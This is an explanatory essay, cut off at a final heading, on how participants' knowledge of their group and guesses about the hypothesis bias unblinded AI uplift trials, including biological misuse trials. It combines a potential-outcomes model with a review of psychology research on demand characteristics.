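# Demand characteristics and hypothesis guessing in unblinded AI uplift trials

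## How knowing one's group can bias an AI uplift trial

An AI uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to an AI arm, which can use the system, or a control arm, which works without it but usually has ordinary internet access. Both arms attempt the same task, and researchers use the difference between their results to estimate the AI's contribution, called uplift.

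The design comes from medicine, where the control group in a drug trial often takes a placebo that looks like the drug, so patients cannot tell which treatment they got. Keeping participants, staff, graders or analysts from knowing who is in which group is called blinding, and a trial whose participants know their group is called open, or unblinded. Uplift trials are generally open because participants can tell whether they have access to a chatbot. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Knowing their group or suspecting the researchers' hopes can make participants try harder, become discouraged, or rely on the AI more than they otherwise would, and the trial's result includes these effects along with the AI's real contribution.

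### What developers and governments do with the estimate

Most tests of AI models involve no users. An evaluator asks the model a set of questions and counts the right answers, which is cheap and repeatable but gives weak evidence of what a novice could accomplish with the model's help. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it runs trials with people on biological weapons risk because the test should resemble the feared scenario and the fair comparison is with the most accessible alternative, the internet. Its participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI developers and found that only Anthropic had reported such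 a trial.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the results of Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3. In their own trial, novices with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate on written and coding tasks in biology as novices without them.

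Governments want the same kind of evidence. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes uplift evaluations as a way to assess how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for non-experts with only the internet. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial on cyberattacks that the institute commissioned, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, which include human uplift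 studies according to the summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

AI uplift studies cover more than misuse. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, seven examined worst-case misuse, while others concerned software engineering, medicine or the social sciences. The median study had 110 participants.

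The question misuse trials must answer is also changing. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, the company already treats several models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It now asks whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or speed them up. A trial on experts would be just as unblinded as one on novices, and experts are probably better at guessing its purpose.

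### Who can be kept from knowing, and who cannot

A trial can hide group assignments from some people while others know them. The 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, which put novices in a biology laboratory for eight weeks, went about as far with blinding as any trial has. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that an independent statistician did the random assignment and loaded the list directly into a database that hid it from staff. Participants worked under pseudonyms and labelled their samples with secret codes. The two coordinators who collected the samples knew the assignments but had no part in design, grading or analysis. The trial put samples from both arms in the same batches before anyone measured them, and the researchers wrote the analysis code before they learned who was in which arm.

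These measures protect the result from a researcher who wants the AI to look useful, or useless. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from older experimental fields to AI trials, calls this danger experimenter expectancy. In its example, an AI enthusiast gives the AI arm a fuller introduction to the tool, or grades work more generously because they know it was AI-assisted. The guidelines advise removing metadata from written work and shuffling the order before grading. This helps, though a grader who has read enough chatbot prose may still recognize it.

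Participants in an AI uplift trial can hardly avoid knowing when they have been given the AI, because using it is the treatment. Hong and colleagues call their trial "investigator-blinded", which is accurate but easy to misread, since they also say that blinding participants to their own assignment was infeasible. Zhang and colleagues say the same of their trial. They write that no placebo for an LLM exists, and that participants' expectations may therefore have biased the estimate. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said blinding is difficult because people use the tool openly, in conversation, and it is central to how they do the task.

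### How participants work out what a study is about

In psychology, a study's *demand characteristics* are the cues from which participants can infer what the researchers expect or want. *Hypothesis guessing* is forming a belief, right or wrong, about what the study is meant to show. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the two as a single threat, but it is useful to separate them because researchers control the cues but not how participants interpret them. Two people can read the same consent form and form opposite beliefs about the study's hypothesis.

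Participants get cues about a study's purpose before the trial begins. A recruitment notice that mentions AI reveals the topic and attracts people with opinions about it. Eligibility rules add further cues. Active Site accepted only people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and turned away anyone who refused random assignment, so participants knew they could have been placed in a different group. The consent form usually has to reveal more, because good practice requires researchers to disclose that AI is involved and that they will log what participants do with it. There is no obvious way to disclose this without revealing the subject of the study.

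The word "uplift" is itself a cue to the hypothesis for participants who see it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that a treatment effect can be positive, negative or zero, whereas "uplift" implies improvement. A form headed "human uplift study" therefore reveals both the topic and the expected direction of the effect.

Training people to use AI is probably a stronger signal to them than any form. At Active Site, all 153 participants took a four-hour course on LLMs before random assignment. The course made sense, because a trial that gives AI to people who cannot use it measures very little. But half of the participants then spent eight weeks without the tool they had just learned to use, which was a very clear sign that they were in the comparison group.

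The restrictions on control participants keep reminding them which group they are in. Active Site's firewalls blocked every known LLM, including the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and the two arms worked in separate rooms. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to search through Google's "Web" tab to avoid these summaries. Each such search is a small reminder of what the other group has. Some participants in that study alternated between working with and without AI from task to task, which controls well for differences in ability but also lets each participant see what is being compared.

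Surveys and instructions can also hint at the hypothesis. During the trial, Active Site asked its control participants whether LLMs would have helped them, which is difficult to answer without thinking about the comparison. Zhang and colleagues "encouraged" participants in their AI arm to use LLMs. That instruction is sensible if the goal is to learn what the models can do for someone who uses them, but it also lets participants know what a good participant does.

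Pay affects how participants act on their beliefs more than it affects the beliefs themselves. Active Site paid by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol. Most of those who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were in-person staff on hourly pay with no reward for performance. The researchers give this as a reason to think that nobody cheated, but it also suggests that a discouraged participant lost nothing by easing off. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that performance rewards can instead tempt people to break the rules of their group, for example by using a commercial chatbot after hours.

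### The reactions

Cues and guesses bias an estimate only if they change participants' performance. They can do this in several ways, and the bias depends greatly on which arm's performance changes.

An *expectancy effect* is a change in performance caused by a participant's belief about how well the treatment works. Someone in the AI arm who is convinced that the AI makes the task doable may start sooner and keep going after a bad first day. Pessimistic beliefs can also affect performance, including in the control arm, where a novice who thinks the task is hopeless without AI may never seriously attempt it.

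*Compensatory rivalry*, also known as the John Henry effect, occurs when control participants hear that others have AI and try harder to show that they can match the treated group without it.

*Resentful demoralization* is the opposite response to the same knowledge. Control participants feel deprived of the treatment and reduce their effort or drop out.

A *Hawthorne effect* is a change in behavior caused by being studied or observed. Participants in an uplift trial know that software records their searches and chats and that staff take attendance. Both arms are observed, so both can react, though not necessarily equally. The AI arm may also be excited about using a new tool. That excitement wears off with time, but a trial lasting an afternoon would end before it did.

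*Over-reliance* here means using or trusting the AI more than is useful for the task because the study seems to call for it. For example, a participant who would normally check an answer in a textbook might accept the chatbot's answer because they assume the researchers are interested in the chatbot.

Hypothesis guessing can contribute to any of these reactions and bias the result in either direction, depending on what the participant guesses and whether she wants to help the researchers. A control participant who thinks the study is meant to show that AI works might ease off a little if she wants to help, or work harder if she is contrary.

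### A model of the bias

Let Y(a, b) be a participant's performance, where *a* is whether she has AI access (1 if she does, 0 if she doesn't) and *b* is what she believes about her condition. The belief *b* can take three values: "AI" (she is in the AI arm), "C" (she is in the control arm), and "N" (a neutral belief that favors neither). This notation extends the potential-outcomes framework, the standard way of reasoning about randomized trials, in which each person has one possible result for each treatment and the researcher sees only one of them.

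An open trial compares people who have AI and know it with people who lack it and know that. Writing E for the average over participants, it estimates

E[Y(1, AI)] − E[Y(0, C)].

Access and belief change together here. Suppose that what the researchers want is the effect of access alone, with belief held neutral:

effect of access = E[Y(1, N)] − E[Y(0, N)].

Each arm's reaction is then the distance between how it performs with its actual belief and how it would have performed with a neutral one:

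AI arm's reaction = E[Y(1, AI)] − E[Y(1, N)]

control arm's reaction = E[Y(0, C)] − E[Y(0, N)].

Add the first reaction to the effect of access, subtract the second, and the neutral terms cancel, leaving exactly what the open trial estimates:

**open estimate = effect of access + AI arm's reaction − control arm's reaction.**

Knowing one's group biases the estimated uplift by the difference between the two groups' reactions to that knowledge. If both groups react by the same amount in the same direction, the bias is zero, however large the reactions are.

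Randomization does not remove this bias. It balances what people bring with them, such as skill, motivation or experience with chatbots, but these beliefs form in response to the assignment and so differ systematically between the arms. A larger sample does not remove the bias either, because it only narrows the margin of error around the sum of the three terms, which is not the quantity of interest. Very small trials are also vulnerable to chance. If each arm has ten people and the outcome is success or failure, one person who would have succeeded but gives up lowers that arm's success rate by ten percentage points.

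Researchers cannot work out the size of the reactions from the equation alone, because the two arms supply only two averages and the equation has three unknowns. To separate the unknowns, researchers need people whose access and belief do not match, such as people who believe they have AI and do not. A sham AI, which researchers describe to participants as AI assistance although it does nothing, is meant to create this mismatch.

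The AI may also work differently for people who trust it. If a skeptic ignores good advice and a believer follows it, access has a larger effect among believers, so the effect of the AI has no single value. Choosing which belief to treat as neutral therefore means choosing the *estimand*, the exact effect a trial is designed to estimate, and a different choice could also be reasonable. People outside trials have expectations about AI too, and Paskov and colleagues leave open whether behavior that comes from expectation is a distortion to remove or a part of realistic use.

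### Why a neutral belief is hard to produce

In a blinded drug trial, neutrality means that the patient starts out knowing she has, say, an even chance of having the real pill, and can't tell from the pill itself whether she does. Noticeable side effects can later reveal which pill she has.

A conversational AI removes that uncertainty with its first useful reply. Participants would soon recognize a sham that answered every question with nonsense, and one that answered sensibly would help them, which makes it a treatment. Researchers could instead hide the comparison by telling control participants only that the study concerns how people solve problems with online resources, without mentioning another group. This brings the control arm closer to neutral, as long as consent rules permit it and participants don't wonder why chatbots are blocked. It does little for the AI arm, whose members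 can see what they have been given and have their own opinions of it.

Another approach is to give every participant an AI model without revealing which one, so that they can be unsure whether they have the stronger model. But such a trial measures how much more the stronger model helps than the weaker one. A government that wants to know how much AI helps beyond what the internet provides would need a different trial.

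### Which way each reaction pushes the estimate

The direction of each bias is easier to determine than its size. Suppose that 10% of people with neutral beliefs succeed at a task without AI and 20% succeed with it, so the effect of access is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 2. The table shows what an open trial would report if each reaction, acting alone, moved the success rate of the affected arm by 5 percentage points.

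| Reaction | Arm and change | Bias in the difference | Success without AI and with AI | Reported difference | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral beliefs) | – | None | 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Compensatory rivalry | Control rises | Too low | 15% and 20% | 5 points | 1.3 |
| Resentful demoralization | Control falls | Too high | 5% and 20% | 15 points | 4.0 |
| Positive expectancy | AI rises | Too high | 10% and 25% | 15 points | 2.5 |
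| Over-reliance on an AI that is usually right | AI rises | Too high | 10% and 25% | 15 points | 2.5 |
| Over-reliance on an AI that is often wrong | AI falls | Too low | 10% and 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| Hawthorne effect, equal in both arms | Both rise | None | 15% and 25% | 10 points | 1.7 |

The ratio is far more sensitive to changes in the control arm. If demoralization lowers the control arm's success rate by five points, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4, while a five-point increase in the AI arm from expectancy raises it only to 2.5. This is because the control arm's success rate is the denominator, and on hard tasks it is small.

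Over-reliance gets two rows because its effect depends on whether the AI is better at the task than its user and on what the graders count. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. On tasks like that, a participant who pasted in the model's answer unread might well gain marks, even though she would understand less and be less prepared if the real task required her to act on the answer. In laboratory work, over-reliance can lower performance. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts from the Active Site trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A participant who followed such advice because that seemed to be the point of the exercise would have done worse than one who ignored it and looked for a video.

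When demoralization leads control participants to quit, it can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on how the researchers handle dropouts. If they count everyone who leaves as a failure, as Hong and colleagues did in their main analysis, the dropouts lower the control arm's success rate and the estimate is too high. If they exclude dropouts, and the weakest participants are the most likely to leave, the remaining control group is more able than the original one and the estimate is too low. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes this second case but concludes that it inflates the apparent effect. That appears to be a mistake, because a more skilled control arm narrows the gap.

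Control participants who secretly use AI also narrow the gap between groups. This is contamination, a breach of the trial's conditions, and it changes *a* in the model, not *b*. But the motive may be the same one that drives rivalry, and contamination and rivalry can't be told apart from the outcome data alone.

Several reactions can occur at once and may partly cancel out. If some control participants try harder out of rivalry while others become demoralized and try less, the control arm's average could end up where it would have been without either reaction, but researchers should not count on this.

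Underestimating and overestimating uplift have different consequences when the estimate informs a safety decision. If the estimate is too low, a developer may release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs, or a government may decide that there is nothing yet to regulate. An estimate that is too high leads to needless restrictions, such as refusals that obstruct legitimate biologists, or a delay to a model that would have done no harm. If a trial finds no uplift, a skeptical reader should therefore ask whether the control arm tried harder out of rivalry or secretly used AI, and whether the AI arm followed bad advice too readily. If it finds large uplift, the reader should ask whether the control arm stopped trying and whether the AI arm did better because it believed in its tool.

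### When both arms react alike

Both groups in a trial are under observation, so the Hawthorne effect may change their scores equally. An equal change cancels out of the difference between the groups but can still alter the ratio, and uplift results are often reported as ratios. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports one, and the survey of earlier trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists others, including 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

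In the same task as before, 10% of participants succeed without AI and 20% with it. If being observed makes everyone more careful and adds 10 percentage points to both arms, the rates become 20% and 30%. The difference is still 10 points, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. The odds ratio, the measure behind the UK institute's figure of 4.7, also falls, from 2.25 to about 1.7. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards at a ratio of 2 would conclude that its model was below that threshold, even though neither arm reacted more than the other.

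A shared reaction can also raise the ratio. If a tedious trial tires participants and lowers success by 5 points in both arms, from 10% to 5% without AI and from 20% to 15% with it, the ratio rises from 2 to 3. Reporting the difference instead doesn't always avoid the problem. If being observed multiplies each arm's original success rate by 1.5, the rates become 15% and 30%, so the ratio stays at 2 but the difference grows from 10 points to 15. Which measure cancels out a shared reaction depends on whether the reaction adds to success rates or multiplies them, and researchers cannot tell which from an open trial alone.

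The ratio is easiest to distort when hardly anyone succeeds unaided, which is common in misuse trials because the tasks of concern are ones that novices ordinarily fail. If the neutral success rates are 2% and 4%, adding two percentage points to each arm lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5. With 100 people in each arm, that means two more participants per arm finishing the task because they were being watched.

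## Laboratory experiments on participants who guess the hypothesis

Psychologists have studied how participants interpret experiments since around 1960, when Martin Orne of Harvard Medical School coined the term "demand characteristics". *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how he came to the subject through hypnosis. He wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does, so he needed a task that people who were not hypnotized would refuse or soon abandon.

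Martin Orne had trouble finding a task so meaningless that participants would refuse it or quit. In one attempt, he gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits and told them to add every neighboring pair, which required 224 additions per sheet. The experimenter took away their watches, said he would return eventually, and gave up after five and a half hours. In a harsher version, participants picked up a card after finishing each sheet, and every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They kept going for several hours, and afterwards they explained the task as an endurance test or something similar.

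Orne described this work as highly informal, with three or four people in each group, so it is weak evidence of how common such obedience is. It does make it plausible that people will put effort into an experiment for reasons other than outside reward. Orne thought they did so because they believed in science and wanted the study to succeed. Participants often asked him afterwards, "Did I ruin the experiment?" In his view, they treated an experiment as a problem to solve by working out its purpose and then responding in a way that supported the hypothesis. He called this being a "good subject" and thought it happened largely without conscious intent.

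Orne also expected the effect to reverse when the cues were too obvious. Participants who become fully aware of what the researcher wants may try so hard to be honest that they bias the result the other way. Cues in uplift trials are seldom subtle, so on Orne's account, participants who guess the hypothesis might not help to confirm it.

### Orne's checks

Orne believed that every experiment contains cues about its purpose, so he looked for ways to measure their effects. The simplest is to ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. He warned that this easily fails because a participant who admits to seeing through the study may invalidate her own data, and the researcher doesn't want to lose the data either. Orne called the result a "pact of ignorance". To avoid it, he recommended starting with a very open question, refusing to accept "I don't know", and leaving specific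 questions until late in the interview. He preferred an interviewer who did not know how the participant had behaved.

*Can Humans Detect AI* (Tabach, 2026) used a light version of this check. Tabach had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned some of them that an AI detector would scan the result. In the last survey question, participants were asked what they thought the study was about, and nobody guessed. This is mildly reassuring, but researchers cannot use a written question to press a reluctant participant for a guess, as Orne's interviewers did.

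Even a good interview leaves it unclear whether a participant's guess affected her performance or the reverse. Someone who got a lot done with an AI may infer from her success that the study was about AI making people productive. Orne's second check avoids this problem by using people from the same population who never do the task. Researchers describe the procedure to them, show them the materials, and ask what the hypothesis must be and how they would have behaved. If their predictions match what real participants did, the cues alone could have produced the result.

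The third check uses simulators. In Orne's hypnosis research, these were people who could not be hypnotized and were told to act as if they had been. A second experimenter tested them alongside hypnotized participants without knowing who was who. The simulators fooled even well-trained hypnotists. Orne cautioned that if simulators can reproduce an effect, this shows only that demand characteristics could explain it, not that they did.

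### The panic button experiment

Orne's best-known test concerned sensory deprivation. Earlier researchers had kept people in muffled rooms with translucent goggles and padded arms, and reported that participants' concentration and perception deteriorated. Many of these studies also involved medical screening, alarming release forms and a panic button. In *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects* (1964), Orne and Scheibe tested whether these procedures could produce the symptoms without any deprivation.

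Twenty male college students each spent four hours, one at a time, in an ordinary room. It was well lit and had comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, and the students could hear sounds from the building and street. For ten of the men, an experimenter in a white coat took a medical history beside a tray labeled "Emergency Tray", had them sign a release form, and showed them a red alarm button. The other ten met an experimenter in business clothes, who told them they were the control group for a sensory deprivation study. They had no button but could knock on the window if they wanted to leave.

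Both groups took tests that earlier researchers had used to detect the effects of deprivation, including tracing a star in a mirror, a timed symbol-matching task and logical deduction. On 13 of 14 measures, the panic-button group differed from the controls in the direction that real deprivation was supposed to produce. Six of those differences met the study's lenient significance threshold of 10%, and a combined test of all 14 measures gave a p-value of 0.001. The panic-button group also grew restless, and several of its members reported odd perceptions. Orne and Scheibe believed that the cues had made the four hours unpleasant and that the men were not acting.

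The sample was only twenty people, and the experimenter knew which group he was testing because he dressed differently for each. The result also has an ambiguity familiar from uplift trials. One group expected trouble and the other had heard that it was only there for comparison, so either group's reaction could have produced the difference between them. Orne remarked that knowing one is a control participant may change the situation materially.

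In the same years, Robert Rosenthal found that experimenters can push results toward what they expect. Orne reports that this bias was largest when experimenters' egos were involved, but shrank markedly when Rosenthal tried to increase it by paying for "good results". Orne suspected that the money had made the experimenters too aware of their own wishes. Half a century later, Klein and colleagues (2012) looked through the method sections of two leading psychology journals and found that they usually gave little or no information about what might have shaped experimenters' expectations or participants' guesses. Uplift trials that hide group assignments from graders and analysts prevent much of the bias Rosenthal found, but participants' guesses about the hypothesis can still affect their behavior.

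### What people do with a guess

Weber and Cook's 1972 review of laboratory research described three kinds of participant besides Orne's good subject. A *faithful* participant follows the instructions and ignores her suspicions about the hypothesis. A *negativistic* one tries to spoil the study. An *apprehensive* one mainly wants to look competent and normal to the people evaluating her.

In an uplift trial, control participants may guess that the researchers expect the AI to help. Good subjects will then put in less effort, negativistic subjects will put in more, and faithful subjects will add no bias. Apprehensive subjects will also work harder, but they would do so whatever the hypothesis was, because they worry about being judged. Participants in the AI arm may worry about this too, so the extra effort could partly cancel out when the two arms are compared.

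Defiance seems to be rare, at least in short online tasks. In one part of a larger project, *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) had 999 people play a simple money game twice. The second time, the instructions said that participants would do the researchers a favor by giving or investing more, or less, than they normally would. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move, and 5% moved in the opposite direction. The request was unusually blunt, so the 65% is not an estimate of the share of good subjects in an ordinary study. The low rate of defiance is more informative, because a blunt request gives contrary participants a clear opportunity to defy it.

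### How the bounding method works

The rest of the project turned demand into something researchers can put limits on. The method starts from the *natural action*, meaning what a participant would do if she had no wish to please the researchers. An ordinary experiment does not reveal it, because the behavior researchers observe already includes a response to whatever cues participants have picked up. de Quidt and colleagues therefore add a cue of their own, which they intend to be stronger than the hidden ones, and point it in both directions:

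1. Researchers randomly divide each arm of the experiment. They tell some participants that they expect them to do more than they normally would, and tell others that they expect less.
2. In each arm, the average among people told "more" is an upper limit on natural behavior, written a⁺. The average among people told "less" is a lower limit, a⁻.
3. The smallest treatment effect consistent with these limits is the treated arm's lower limit minus the control arm's upper limit, a⁻(1) − a⁺(0).
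4. The largest is the treated arm's upper limit minus the control arm's lower limit, a⁺(1) − a⁻(0).

The method depends on two assumptions. One is that the cues do not backfire on average, so people told "more" don't do less. The other is that the explicit cue is at least as informative as the hidden ones. The reason is easiest to see in the model that de Quidt and colleagues use. Put a participant's belief about what the researchers want on a scale from −1 (certain that they want less) to +1 (certain that they want more). Suppose the design contains a hidden cue pointing toward "more", which she thinks has probability *p* of being informative and is otherwise noise. The researchers then add an explicit cue pointing toward "less", to which she gives probability *q*. Her belief becomes

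belief = (p − q) / (1 − pq).

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, the participant's belief is −0.5, meaning she thinks the researchers want less. The explicit cue has outweighed the hidden one, so her behavior falls below her natural action and can serve as a lower limit. If q is only 0.3, her belief is about +0.24. She still thinks the researchers want more, so the method's lower limit is too high. An uplift trial could have this problem, because a sentence of instructions might not outweigh weeks of stronger cues.

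De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 tasks, most of them games in which people divide, invest or report amounts of money. The weak cue stated an expectation, such as that participants would invest more than they normally would. The strong cue asked for the change as a favor. Each cue had an upward version, for more of the behavior, and a downward version, for less. Participants given the upward weak cue differed from those given the downward one by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and the difference was not statistically significant in most tasks. With the strong cue, the average difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. Because these figures compare upward cues with downward cues, the shift from uncued behavior in either direction is usually smaller.

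One task resembles an uplift trial most closely because it measured performance. Participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair of presses. Some earned nothing for their score and others earned one cent per 100 points. The table gives average scores, rounded to the nearest ten, with the strong cue and with no cue.

| Pay for performance | Asked to work less hard | No cue | Asked to work harder |
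|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,020 | 1,360 | 1,620 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 1,800 | 1,900 | 1,970 |

Without cues, pay raised the score by about 540 points. The lower limit is the score of paid participants who were trying to work less hard minus that of unpaid participants who were trying to work harder: 1,800 − 1,620 = 180. The upper limit, with the cues reversed, is 1,970 − 1,020 = 950. Pay therefore raised the score even if demand opposed it as strongly as the favor request could, but the size of the increase becomes very uncertain. The weak cue gave a much narrower range, from 530 to 588. Which range to trust depends on how strong the hidden cues in the original experiment were, and the data don't show that.

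### Telling participants the hypothesis

A more direct test is to tell some participants what the researchers expect and see whether the treatment effect grows. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. They repeated well-known political science experiments, such as one on whether people prefer news from an outlet that favors their party. Before each experiment, they gave a random subset of respondents either a hint about the hypothesis or a full statement of it. They then subtracted the treatment effect among uninformed respondents from the effect among informed ones. The difference should be positive if informed respondents try to confirm the hypothesis.

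Mummolo and Peterson found no consistent difference between respondents who were told the hypothesis and those who were not. In the only borderline result, revealing the hypothesis made respondents less likely to confirm it, as Orne's leaning-over-backwards idea would predict. This result did not recur when they repeated the experiment. They also tried paying people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the bonus increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on support for military force and by a borderline five points in one on welfare. It had no detectable effect in samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

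Some people in an uninformed group may guess the hypothesis on their own, so comparing that group with an informed one could miss existing demand effects. About a third of uninformed respondents picked the right hypothesis from a list. Mummolo and Peterson therefore checked whether people who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed larger effects in the next. The estimated effect was six percentage points larger for these people, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the difference is real and entirely due to demand, it would have raised the average treatment effect from about 18 points to 21. A bias of that size would matter mainly for small effects.

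The null result has held up in newer work. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people on the recruitment platform Prolific, published as *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed about the study but not how they divided money, judged a moral dilemma or rated a social group. De Quidt and colleagues, by contrast, found that even the weak cue raised giving in a money-dividing game by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two studies used different wording and different participants, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

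Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to produce false results, as a dishonest researcher might, by giving strong cues in opposite directions to the two arms of four classic experiments. They used one laboratory sample and two online samples. The cues never eliminated or reversed a real difference, but they did produce some false positives in the larger online samples when the true difference was zero. The true difference would also be zero in an uplift trial of a model that gives no help, so even a small demand effect could be mistaken for uplift.

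The broadest evidence is less reassuring than these individual studies. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 effects from 52 studies that manipulated explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), enough to move a person from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile.

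The effect varies widely around its average of 0.21 standard deviations. Coles and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.46 to +0.89. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they report, roughly a quarter are negative, meaning that the cue moves people away from the hypothesis. Researchers therefore cannot correct an uplift estimate by subtracting 0.21 standard deviations, because the correction might have the wrong sign in a particular trial.

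### Noticing, wanting and being able

Much of this variation makes sense if demand affects results only when a participant notices what the researchers expect, wants to go along with it, and can produce the behavior. Corneille and Lush proposed a similar scheme in 2023, distinguishing awareness of the hypothesis, motivation to comply with it, and the strategy a participant uses. Tabach used their scheme in designing the writing experiment.

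The model behind the bounding method gives the same idea a rough mathematical form:

change in behavior ≈ belief × desire to please ÷ cost of changing.

Belief is on the −1 to +1 scale used above, and the cost term measures how quickly the money or effort required of a participant increases as she moves away from her natural action. Because the terms multiply, strong cues have no effect on a participant who doesn't care what the researchers want, and eagerness has no effect if she has no idea what that is.

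Many survey respondents don't notice the hypothesis even when they are told it. Mummolo and Peterson found that stating the hypothesis explicitly raised the share who later identified it by only 14 to 19 percentage points in their first survey, and by less in the Qualtrics samples. People who forget the hypothesis within minutes can't do much to confirm it, but participants in an uplift trial are unlikely to forget whether they have a chatbot.

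Wanting to please the researchers explains other cases better. Participants in Woodley and colleagues' experiments noticed the hypothesis, since their beliefs about it changed, but they behaved as before. De Quidt and colleagues found that their weak and strong cues shifted beliefs about the hypothesis by similar amounts, yet the strong cue changed behavior more than four times as much. The strong cue asked for a favor, which probably made people more willing to comply. It may also have made them more certain of what the researchers wanted, but a two-option question about the hypothesis could not detect that.

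Survey experiments differ most from uplift trials in participants' ability to enlarge the treatment effect. A respondent in a typical survey experiment sees only one version of the materials, so she would have to work out what the other group saw and which way her own answer should differ. Mummolo and Peterson suspect that most people cannot do this, and the mixed results of their bonus support that view. In an uplift trial, everyone knows what the other arm has, so a control participant who wants the AI to look useful can easily see that she should do badly.

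The online setting also removes some of the reasons participants have to please researchers. Mummolo and Peterson point out that, under theories of demand, the effect should be weakest in experiments without personal contact. A novice who sees the same staff in a laboratory for eight weeks has more reason to care what they think. So the conclusion de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson reach in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, that good design is normally enough to deal with demand, applies only partly to uplift trials. Good design usually includes hiding the study's purpose, which an uplift trial can do only to a limited extent.

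The panic button experiment exposes a further gap in this account. If Orne and Scheibe were right that the men's discomfort was real, the men's performance changed because of what they expected to happen, and they need not have wanted to please anyone. Experiments that reveal a hypothesis and find no change are good evidence against deliberate helpfulness but weaker evidence against expectancy effects, because learning what a researcher predicts about news preferences gives a respondent little reason to feel more or less capable.

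### Why difficult tasks offer only partial protection

Most of the experiments above measure a choice or an opinion, which people can change at will. Uplift trials measure performance on difficult tasks. A novice who wants the AI to look good cannot carry out a laboratory protocol correctly just by deciding to, though she could easily fail on purpose. This suggests that demand characteristics can lower scores on skilled tasks but can hardly raise them.

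A thought experiment based on Orne's simulators supports part of the argument. Suppose researchers asked control participants to perform as if an expert chatbot had coached them. Most would still fail because they would lack the knowledge they were pretending to have. Participants in the AI arm, however, could easily perform as if they had received no help.

But people can raise their scores if they have been holding back effort. In the key-pressing task, the request to work harder raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations among people who earned nothing for performance. Among those paid by the point, who were presumably already trying, it raised scores by only 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Participants in uplift trials that pay by the hour may therefore also be holding back effort. Key-pressing requires no knowledge, and extra effort will help less when someone doesn't understand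 the task. It can still lead her to read another page or repeat a failed step, and Orne's participants, who worked through stacks of additions, suggest that people will persist in this way for hours.

When the model is better at the task than its users, participants in the AI arm can also raise their scores by over-relying on the model, which takes no skill and little effort. The difficulty of the task therefore limits how much demand characteristics can raise scores in the control arm, but does much less to stop them from inflating scores in the AI arm.

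People can do worse on purpose, but they may not want to, because it hurts their pride and sometimes loses them money. When de Quidt and colleagues asked unpaid participants in a key-pressing task to work less hard as a favor, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations. Among participants paid by the point, scores fell by 0.15, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. A bonus for good results, or simply a wish to look competent, would probably keep deliberate underperformance in an uplift trial small. Control participants who become discouraged, however, do worse whether or not they want to please the researchers.

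## The Hawthorne studies and the reactions of control groups

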